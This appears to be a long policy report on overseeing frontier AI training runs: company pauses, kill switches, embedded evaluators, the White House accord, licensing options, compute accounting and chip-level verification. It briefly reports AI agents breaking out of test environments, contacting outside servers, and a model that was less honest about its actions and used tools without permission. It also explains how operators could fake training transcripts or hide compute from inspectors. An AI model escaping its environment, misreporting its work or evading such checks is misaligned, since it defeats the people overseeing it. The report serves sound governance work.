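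An alert also has to lead to action. Since August, OpenAI has aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But the run of 20 September continued for hours after an alert, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as describing "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Triggers should therefore be events that anyone can recognise, such as any contact with an outside server, and the run should stop before staff debate whether stopping it was necessary.

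### Between training and release

Risk can increase when training ends. During training, the model is behind several barriers, but once it is in internal use, OpenAI's staff can give it access to much of the internet and to their chat system, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

Company policies have been slower to cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the California and EU laws, applies to released models and only in some cases to internal ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards during development only for models at its highest risk level, "Critical". Models one level below needed them only before deployment.

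In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks or use outside tools without asking permission. The decision shows that a review can stop a release, but it was a relatively easy one, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model would not have been good for users. It would be harder to hold back a model that customers loved but the safety team distrusted.

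### The pauses of 2026

Companies paused work several times in 2026 after their agents broke out of test and training environments.

| When | Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July | OpenAI | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools | Until each job met new rules |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
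| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI reported the end of the third pause in its later post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and said it had also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations.

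These pauses are expensive. Eleven idle days would cost Tarn about $18 million in chip rent, and OpenAI has far more chips. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of OpenAI's research jobs were still on hold in mid-August while engineers moved them to more secure systems. The last pause also led to a lasting change, because the models no longer had internet access when training resumed on 1 October.

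In each case, though, the company that paused also decided when it was safe to resume. Earlier company policies had tried to settle part of this in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes conditions under which developers would halt development if their protections were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in that situation. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some work six months later, but outsiders had lost a promise they could hold it to.

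### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator who works on site and has access to the developer's systems can check conditions that an occasional visitor would miss. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators in September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has since given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the hidden text. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in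 Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of "deep access", including source code, training data and monitoring systems where an assessment needs them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi sets out the terms:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
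|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what staff tell them |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
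| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

He welcomes the work but argues it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to, and none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also see the arrangement as a retreat. They may hold a grievance, but the published scope of the work supports their view.

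Both companies choose their own evaluators. An authority could instead keep a list of approved evaluators and assign one to each developer. It could also ask to see the redacted passages itself. For T-7, it would mainly need the right to see any transcript from the run without naming it in advance.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

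- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that make sure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
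- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these teams and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor chooses a testing method. By the definition used here, its four layers are a framework for guardrails, because it doesn't specify what must happen if a control fails. It also contains little about facilities. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own three of the five largest sites in Epoch's November ranking,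 and none of them signed, although the developers that use those sites did.

The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that each would hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold their first board committee meetings on compliance by then. An auditor hired in December may therefore have to wait a month for the standards to audit against. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could make the audits easier to compare.

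OpenAI presents its four November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. METR's planned second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, is the closest match to the audit the accord describes, but in November METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on its scope.

### Licensing, notice or voluntary commitments

Under a licensing system, Tarn couldn't begin T-7 until the authority approved it. Under notice with a power to object, Tarn would file its plans and could start after, say, 30 days unless the authority told it to wait or change something. Under voluntary commitments, Tarn would decide for itself whether to start.

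#### Licensing

A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer and applies before anything has gone wrong. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that binding rules would also hold every company to the same standards and reduce the competitive pressure to neglect safety. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre both propose systems that rely on licences. Licensing makes most sense if a single bad run could do irreversible harm.

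Deciding what earns a licence is difficult because there is no accepted standard for a safety case, so an official would have to rely on judgement. Officials who expect blame for a disaster but not for a delay will tend to ask for more documents. If chips sat idle for 30 days, Tarn would lose about $50 million in rent, although a company could avoid most of this loss by applying early.

Delays could also cause a country to lose its lead. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it grows by about 14% in 30 days and almost 50% in 90. A review that held back one country's developers for three months before every run would let unregulated rivals catch up noticeably. Rivals would catch up much less if the developers kept building their next clusters and preparing data during the review.

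A rule that applied to everyone would hurt small developers most. Suppose a safety case takes ten people three months and costs $500,000.

| Run | H100s for 90 days | Chip rent | Safety case as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-7, about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 35,000 | $151 million | 0.3% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | $14 million | 4% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | $1.4 million | 36% |

A full safety case therefore seems reasonable at the top of this range and excessive at the bottom. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers smaller developers a template that starts with inexpensive preliminary evaluations and adds more demanding requirements only as their models approach the frontier.

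#### Notice with a power to object

This option lets most runs start on time and saves the authority's effort for the doubtful ones. To object, the authority only has to find a specific fault, such as a failed stopping drill, and doesn't need a complete theory of safe training. The weakness is that a run can go ahead if the authority doesn't respond, so an understaffed office would let dangerous runs through without reading the files. Allowing the office to extend the deadline once would help, but it would still need staff who understand the files.

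The closest US policy applies to the release of models rather than their training. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government access to advanced models before they become public. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. PPC Land (2026) attributes the delay in signing the stricter draft to pushback from industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the final order (Fortune, 2026), which suggests that they don't find a month very burdensome. By the time the government gets access, however, the training run is over and the developer's own staff may have been using the model for weeks.

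Proposals differ on who should carry out the assessments. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would build a national framework around CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. In a critique, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the blueprint assumes a new industry of private assessors, and argues that government assessors could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier laboratories. The Institute also wants a workable rule on liability for severe harm, because it thinks the other duties may have little force without one.

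#### Voluntary commitments

Voluntary measures are quick and can be technically detailed. OpenAI announced Control Room seven weeks after the September failure, and no legislature could have designed it in that time. Companies can also correct a bad rule the following week.

Voluntary safety commitments are weakest when keeping them would help a competitor. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) relays a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge the following year. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes Altman discussing a coordinated pause with rival laboratories, but such a pause might be hard to agree on. Competition law adds to the problem, since rivals that agree to slow down could face an antitrust case,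 while companies that obey a law do not. Voluntary commitments also place no limits on developers that don't make them.

OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities. Two weeks later, the company proposed international technical standards but said they were not meant as a system for licensing or approving models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). The two positions are consistent because a law can set conditions for training runs without requiring approval for each one, though a company also has obvious reasons to prefer rules that never make it wait for permission.

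It seems best for a domestic authority to start by requiring notice of runs the size of T-7, with the power to object to them. Requiring permission makes more sense after a warning sign, because by then the authority has something specific to judge. Under that rule, Tarn would have had to stop when its agent reached an outside website on day 40, and could have resumed only after showing the authority what it had fixed. Waiting would be expensive, so the authority should also have a deadline for deciding.

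## Checking what a declared cluster was used for

Tarn's notice and the operator's monthly reports give the authority a full account of run T-7, but every figure in it comes from a company with an interest in the result. To check such an account, the authority has to answer two questions that Baker and colleagues treat separately. The first is whether the declared work was what the operator says it was, so that the models and outputs in the records came from the computations listed beside them. The second is whether the declared work accounts for everything the site's chips could have done.

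An operator's records could pass a test for accuracy but fail one for completeness, or the reverse. The operator might describe 90% of its workloads truthfully and leave out the rest, or log every hour but label a forbidden training run as customer service.

### The procedure

Suppose inspectors want to check one month's use of the 10,000 H100s that the reseller Oakline rents at Harrow Point. They could do so with records, trusted computers and people, in this order:

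1. Count the chips, and have a random sample prove their identity.
2. Multiply the number of chips by the hours in the month, and compare the result with the hours in the logs.
3. Collect a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every record for the month.
4. Choose workloads at random.
5. Obtain the model, inputs and settings for those workloads, and repeat part of each one on trusted hardware.
6. Compare the new results with the recorded ones.
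7. Interview staff separately, and come back at short notice.

The inspectors have to collect the hashes before they choose which workloads to check. Otherwise the operator could wait to hear which records they want and rewrite only those. No authority has publicly reported carrying out the whole procedure at an AI data center.

### Do the hours add up?

Scher and Thiergart call the second step compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. A developer could similarly show that it trained no model above a FLOP limit, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by verifying all its workloads and showing that their operations add up to the total capacity of its data centers.

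In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Harrow Point's own report assigns all of them to Oakline, because it uses bookings, and bookings always add up. Any gap appears only in the tenant's logs of actual workloads, which might look like this:

| Entry in Oakline's logs | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for large customers | 3,312,000 | 46% |
| Inference for smaller customers | 2,376,000 | 33% |
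| Idle | 648,000 | 9% |
| Faults and maintenance | 288,000 | 4% |
| Unexplained | 576,000 | 8% |
| Total | 7,200,000 | 100% |

The unexplained 8% equals 800 chips running all month. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the same gap every month for a year would just about reach it. It is also 80 times the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. A domestic regulator could reasonably write to Oakline to ask about the gap, while a treaty inspector would have to treat it as a possible violation.

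The other rows need checking too, because an operator can hide work by declaring more hours than a job needed. Suppose Oakline's inference ran at 30% utilisation according to the logs, but competent engineers could have run it at 40%. The same work would have needed three-quarters of the declared hours, leaving about 20% of the cluster free for something else. To detect this, inspectors need a good estimate of how fast a given workload can run on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. An operator could also hide work by declaring the hours idle, though power meters could help to check this.

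### How many checks are enough?

If a share *f* of the items is in breach and inspectors check *s* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − f)^s

If a fraction f of chips is in breach, a check of one randomly chosen chip misses the breach with probability 1 − f, and s such checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^s. If 1% of chips are in breach, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are in breach, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, applies the formula to model outputs and calculates that re-running 3,200 of them would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of outputs.

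The formula doesn't depend on the cluster's size, so 3,000 checks are as informative at a site with a million chips as at one with 100,000. This keeps inspections affordable, but a small share of a very large site can still be a lot of computing. At Colossus 2, 0.1% of the capacity is about 1,475 H100-equivalents, which could perform 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. An authority that wants to detect a fixed amount of hidden training therefore has to check more items at bigger sites.

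The formula also assumes that the selection is random, that the operator can't predict it, and that inspectors recognise every breach they check. If they recognise only half, they need about 600 checks instead of 300. The sample should also be small compared with the total, but if it isn't, the formula only understates the chance of detection.

Inspectors should sample chip-hours rather than jobs. Suppose Oakline's log for the month lists 20,000 jobs, and one of them is a forbidden training run that used 8% of the chip-hours under a false label. If inspectors pick 300 jobs at random, they have a 1.5% chance of including it. If they instead pick a random chip and a random moment, and check the job the log lists for that chip at that time, 36 picks give them a 95% chance of including it.

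Even a 95% chance of detection deters only those who want to avoid being caught. Researchers in this field usually assume a "covert adversary", which cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. That describes most companies and many governments, but perhaps not a state that is about to leave the agreement anyway. A commenter on one of Cankaya's drafts notes that the risk of detection may also not deter a misaligned AI model acting on its own inside a compliant company.

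### Shavit's snapshots and transcripts

Much of this approach comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model. Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to examine a chip and find out whether it had been used in a forbidden training run months earlier.

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's built-in software pauses the work briefly at random moments, copies those weights to the operator's storage, and calculates a hash of the copy. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectors trust. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy was made. An inspector later checks the chip's serial number, reads the hashes, and looks for signs of tampering.

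The number of inspections needed comes from the sampling formula, adjusted because a chip can reveal a forbidden run only if it both took part and saved a snapshot. If a chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. Suppose 2,000 of a company's 100,000 chips spent the past 30 days on the forbidden part of a run. A randomly chosen chip then has a 1.9% chance of revealing the run, and inspecting 157 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

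Large runs are much easier to catch than small ones because they occupy more chips. Shavit calculates that, for an owner of 100,000 H100s, a 90% chance of detecting a run the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP) requires about 24,300 chip inspections a year. The same chance requires 771 inspections for a run of about 10^25 FLOP and 60 for one of about 10^26. These numbers apply to runs that reach at least twice the stated limit, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a breach. Catching runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide would take roughly 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

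A snapshot alone does not show where its numbers came from, so the developer also keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. Inspectors pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training steps from the earlier one to the later one, and measure how far their result is from the later checkpoint. If the distance is within a small tolerance, the segment passes. Shavit adapted this test from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a disputed model.

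#### How to fake a transcript

Other researchers soon found ways to fool the original test, and inspectors face a harder version of the problem. Unlike a thief who claims somebody else's model, a developer hiding a forbidden run knows how the model was trained, and may be willing to use more computing power on a false transcript than on the run itself.

Some ways of disguising a training run have simple remedies. A developer could present one long run as many short ones, each starting where the previous one stopped. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short code. Fine-tuning legitimately starts from a finished model, so its transcript would have to link to that model's history. Developers could also submit hashes of their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights a snapshot will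 capture. Inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. These measures don't prove that faking a transcript is impractical, which Shavit leaves as an open problem.

#### What it would take to re-run T-7

The interval between checkpoints determines how much storage and computing the check needs. If T-7's model has a trillion weights, each checkpoint takes up at least two terabytes, and more with the extra data the training software needs to resume. The table shows what it would take to re-run 300 random segments of the 90-day run.

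| Time between checkpoints | Storage | Computing for 300 segments, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 4.3 petabytes | 14% |
| Ten minutes | 26 petabytes | 2.3% |
| One minute | 259 petabytes | 0.23% |

Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. Hourly checkpoints bring the computing overhead close to 20%, while saving one every minute avoids that overhead but makes storage extremely expensive. If training were exactly repeatable, Tarn could avoid most of the extra computing and storage by saving hourly checkpoints plus a hash for every minute, and recreating a particular minute when inspectors asked for it.

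### Why the same computation gives different answers

Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips round numbers, so the result depends on the order in which they add them. A calculator that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. An AI chip does many additions in parallel, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of queries the chip handles together (the batch size).

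Inspectors could accept approximate matches, as proof-of-learning does, but an operator could then hide messages in the small variations, or add unreported queries to a batch and blame the differences on rounding.

Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, tested how much of this variation is really random. Under fixed conditions, repeated runs gave identical results to the last bit, even on different physical chips of the same type. The exceptions were a few software routines in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they happen to finish. Without such routines, an inspector can reproduce a model's output exactly from five pieces of information:

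- the type of chip;
- the exact weights;
- how the operator divided the model among chips;
- the versions of the software;
- the batch size at each step.

Usually only the batch size changes while a model is running, and recording it takes one extra number per step. Rounding errors then become useful evidence, because re-running the work with falsely declared software or a false batch size will often give a different result. The evidence is incomplete, since some neighbouring batch sizes produce the same output. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses software for its V4 models that makes results independent of batch size. This makes re-running easier, but inspectors can no longer detect extra queries from the output alone.

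The inspectors don't need the same chips either. Cankaya built a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chip types on ordinary processors. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, its output matched that of the real chips exactly in the blocks tested, including 71 million intermediate values from one attention block, which relates words to each other. Cankaya estimates that a day's checks on a much larger model would take between 3 and 275 server processors, depending on the number and length of the samples. Imitating the rounding would multiply this by at least ten, so the upper end is closer to 3,000 processors, which is still small compared with a cluster of 100,000 AI chips.

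#### Training and false alarms

These results cover inference only. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the weights. Some common software for this pass uses the routines that produce random differences. Deterministic alternatives exist, and Cankaya says frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a later working draft by Cankaya, proposes a complete system based on re-running. A critic in the comments below it objected that every library, compiler and data pipeline would have to be repeatable at once, and that any software update could break this. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal for inference. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, which seems to fit the current evidence.

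The critic also pointed out the risk of false alarms, which could be the more serious problem. Suppose 0.1% of honest workloads fail to match because of hardware faults or missing settings. In 3,000 checks, an honest operator would have three failures on average, as many as one who falsified 0.1% of the records. A cheat could keep violations below this level and blame each failure on a fault. Repeating a failed check would rule out a fault in the inspectors' own machines, but not one in the original run. Inspectors would first have to measure the failure rate at cooperative sites and agree with operators on what happens after a mismatch.

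A domestic regulator has an easier task. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often make up for missing technology. An official who can legally read Tarn's code and question its engineers may not need a bit-for-bit match.

### When inference is part of training

Even if Oakline's records pass every test and the sampled outputs came from the declared model, the customer may still have used those outputs for training. Tarn, for example, could rent Oakline's chips through a subsidiary to generate attempts for T-7's reinforcement learning in the same building. Re-running the work would confirm which model produced the text, but not how the text was used afterwards.

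Changes in the weights can help inspectors distinguish reinforcement learning from serving customers. A company that serves customers may use the same weights for weeks, while reinforcement learning typically updates them throughout the run. If each log entry included a hash of the weights, inspectors could spot a model that changed every few minutes. A developer could avoid detection by generating a large stock of attempts with fixed weights and training on them later. Inspectors would then have to start from T-7's transcript, trace the training data to its source, and look for the matching inference logs.

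Reinforcement learning also weakens one of Shavit's protections, because a developer can't submit a hash of training data that the model hasn't generated yet. Tarn could instead submit a hash of each group of attempts before using it to update the weights. Inspectors would check separately that the model produced those attempts and that the update followed from them. They would need saved copies of any responses from websites or other programs, which might respond differently during the check.

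Chip-hours used to generate attempts for a training run should count as training in the capacity balance. Work that serves both training and another purpose, such as customer conversations that later become training data, needs its own row. Workloads unrelated to AI need separate treatment because Shavit found no straightforward way to tell from a chip whether it was training a neural network or running something like a climate model.

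### A data center that both sides trust

To re-run part of T-7, inspectors need its weights, code and data, which Tarn would never give to a competitor and might not want to give to a government. Shavit suggests re-running it on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Tarn first gives the inspectors only hashes of the files, and later loads the files themselves into the cluster. The cluster checks them against the hashes, repeats the selected segments, and outputs only whether the run followed the rules.

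In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider a jointly trusted data center for agreements between states. Hardware that both governments will trust is hard to find, because each has to assume that the other could have tampered with a chip during manufacture, in ways that even an electron microscope might miss. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty would trust, but according to Cankaya's draft, they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

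Cankaya proposes avoiding shared chips. The inspected state, the inspecting state and a third party would each bring a small cluster with its own hardware and software. All three clusters would be inside the inspected data center and receive the same files. Their outputs would leave the data center only if they matched, and would normally be little more than a pass or the hashes of suspicious records. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as fused glass fibres that split a signal, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

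Within each cluster, a simple trusted device would send the work to faster chips without including the result the operator had declared, so a compromised chip couldn't just copy it. A malicious device could still leak one bit of information each time it deliberately failed, so the two sides would need to agree on a maximum number of faults.

Cankaya thinks the whole arrangement could be as small as three server racks. That looks like enough for inference, but tight for a run like T-7. If each party had one GB200 rack, re-running 300 one-minute segments would take about 40 days. With ten-minute segments, it would take more than a year.

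#### Proofs instead of re-running

A zero-knowledge proof would make the shared room unnecessary. It lets an operator prove mathematically that a computation produced a certain output without revealing the private data it used. Generating the proof is slow, however. Cankaya's draft cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).

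Even at that speed, proofs would be useful for checking a random sample of requests. A hundred chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none of them failed, inspectors could say with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic and don't reproduce the chips' exact rounding, and they still take too much computation for large training runs.

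### Interviews and visits at short notice

Interviews with data center staff could reveal things that logs don't record. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple and well established, but their effectiveness uncertain because some people lie well. Better lie detectors might help, though the researchers warn that such tools could easily be abused.

Interviews will probably work best if they cover the workloads that inspectors have just sampled. A 90-day run on 35,000 chips will have crashed many times, and the engineers on call should remember roughly the same crashes that are recorded in the log. Inspectors could ask several of them separately who started a job, what it was for and what went wrong, because keeping a false story consistent across ten people is much harder than changing a label in a file.

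A surprise visit is better at catching hidden equipment than hidden software, because moving a rack takes far longer than stopping a run. An operator with a stopping system as fast as OpenAI's Control Room could stop a forbidden run while the inspectors were still signing in. As soon as they arrive, inspectors should request a list of the jobs running, then compare it with the log that the operator submits the next day.

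Inspectors should also pick chips from the register and look for them on the floor, which reveals any that have gone missing. They should then choose racks at random and check that the chips in them are in the register, to find undeclared chips. Without this second check, an operator could keep 500 extra chips in the same hall, and the capacity balance would not include their hours.

Some operators will refuse to let foreign inspectors into the building. Shavit suggests they could remove the storage drives and send the selected servers to a neutral site for inspection. This protects the developer's files, but the inspectors can't look around the hall.

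### What exists so far

Nobody appears to have built Shavit's full system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, still classes proof-of-learning and the checking of training transcripts as "requires R&D". Each published prototype covers a small part of the problem.

Cankaya's emulator is the strongest of them for re-running, but it covers only Nvidia chips and can't yet emulate mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier models are of this type. Cankaya got identical results from repeated runs of several such models on real chips, and expects that extending the emulator to them will need no new arithmetic. For short texts on newer chips, Nvidia's software also sometimes uses undisclosed routines that the emulator can't reproduce.

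*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working platform that trains a model and issues a signed record with hashes of the training inputs and outputs, so that anyone can detect later changes. It handles only classification and regression on tables and images, which is far from training a frontier language model. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training through its gradients (the calculated corrections to the weights), describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems optimised for speed. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is also working on re-running computations so that auditors can confirm that a data center is using an approved model rather than training a new one, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*.

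An authority that started now could count chips, balance hours, interview staff and run trial checks on samples of inference. It could check Oakline's customer service more closely than Tarn's training run, though the training run is the greater concern. In the discussion of the draft, Cankaya suggests starting with inference anyway and relying on tests of the finished models until methods for checking training are ready. Those tests can show what a model can do, but not how much compute went into it or whether Tarn trained a second, undeclared model.

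## Monitoring devices on and around the chips

Most of the evidence about Oakline's 10,000 chips comes from logs that Oakline or its landlord wrote, but hardware could give inspectors evidence of their own. Some devices only observe the chips, by measuring their power use, copying their network traffic or recording who opens a rack. Others restrict the chips, by slowing the links between them, stopping them when a licence expires, or leaving out functions that training needs.

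The difference matters most when a device fails. A broken power meter leaves the authority with less evidence, but a broken licensing system may cut off service to every customer in the building. Restrictions will also meet more resistance because they give somebody power over another company's or country's computers. But they can prevent a violation that an observing device could only reveal, perhaps after the run was over.

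### Devices that observe

#### Power meters

A meter on each rack records how much electricity the chips use and when. Inspectors estimate how much the declared work should have used and compare the estimate with the reading.

Suppose Oakline's log lists 9% of its chip-hours as idle, equivalent to 900 chips, but those chips were secretly training a model. A busy H100 draws up to 700 watts. If an idle one draws 100, the cluster would use about 540 kilowatts more than if the log were accurate. The whole cluster can draw around 14 megawatts, so the difference is about 4%, which an ordinary commercial meter can measure. It is harder to predict to within 4% how much power the cluster should use if the log is accurate. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power use among their open research problems.

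Power use also gives some clues about the type of work a cluster is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then wait for data together, so their power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. During inference, it varies more with customer demand. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify workloads this way if a state was trying to disguise them. It might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the power use of known workloads on that cluster.

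Inspectors have to trust whoever made, installed and calibrated the meters. But they can check the readings against the utility's meter, because the power used by the racks and the cooling should add up to the building's total.

#### Network monitors

A network tap copies the data that passes between chips. The simplest version only counts bytes, which is enough to show which chips exchange a lot of data. If ten of Oakline's supposedly separate customers were exchanging terabytes with each other, an inspector would have good reason to ask why.

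A fuller version would record the data itself, so that a trusted cluster could check whether the declared workload would have produced it. The volume is a problem because a link of 400 gigabits per second, a common speed for an H100, carries 4.3 petabytes a day when full, and ten thousand such links would carry 43 exabytes. A practical monitor would have to keep hashes of most of the traffic and full copies of a small random sample. Researchers also have yet to work out how to show from such data that a cluster ran the claimed workload and nothing else.

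The tap has access to model weights and customer data, so the operator has to trust that it won't leak them, and the inspectors have to trust that it copies everything. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the device. Taps can be added to existing clusters, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips, presumably because some traffic never leaves the server.

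#### Cameras and seals

Inspectors with access to the building could start using cameras immediately, mainly to show that declared chips stay there. A tamper-evident seal leaves a sign, such as a broken fibre loop, if somebody opens a rack. Neither device shows what the chips compute. Inspectors have to trust the people who install and check the seals, and the cameras have to sign their recordings so that nobody can swap in old footage.

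Repairs make seals inconvenient. At the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, 500 of Oakline's chips would fail each year, so technicians would break a seal more than once a day. Inspectors would have to stay on site or let the technicians reseal the racks on camera.

#### Attestation by the chip

In attestation, a chip provides evidence of which software a server loaded. When the server starts, a protected part of the hardware calculates a hash of the software and signs it with the chip's private key. An inspector compares the hash with those of approved software. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, available on the H100 and later data center chips, combines attestation with encryption that stops a cloud provider from reading its customers' data.

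*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), based on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, considers having chips report particular facts about a workload, such as how much computing it used, without revealing the model or data.

A signed hash of the software may not show whether Oakline trained a model or only ran one, because standard AI software can do both. To prove that it only ran models, Oakline would have to use a narrower program that can't train them, and attest to the weights as well. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, but checking the code a chip runs is still an open problem when someone has deliberately obscured it.

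Attestation also requires trusting the company that designed the chip, the plant that manufactured it and everyone who handled its keys. An American regulator might accept Nvidia's assurance, even though Nvidia makes its money from the companies under inspection, but a rival state probably wouldn't. In any case, Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

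#### A secure processor beside the chip

Researchers have proposed adding a separate secure processor, known as a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared workload. It could also restrict which other chips the AI chip communicates with.

A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both processors. In some designs, it would destroy the AI chip if it detected an attempt to open the enclosure. At the 2025 price used earlier, each false alarm in an enclosure around an eight-chip server would destroy about $250,000 worth of chips.

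### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

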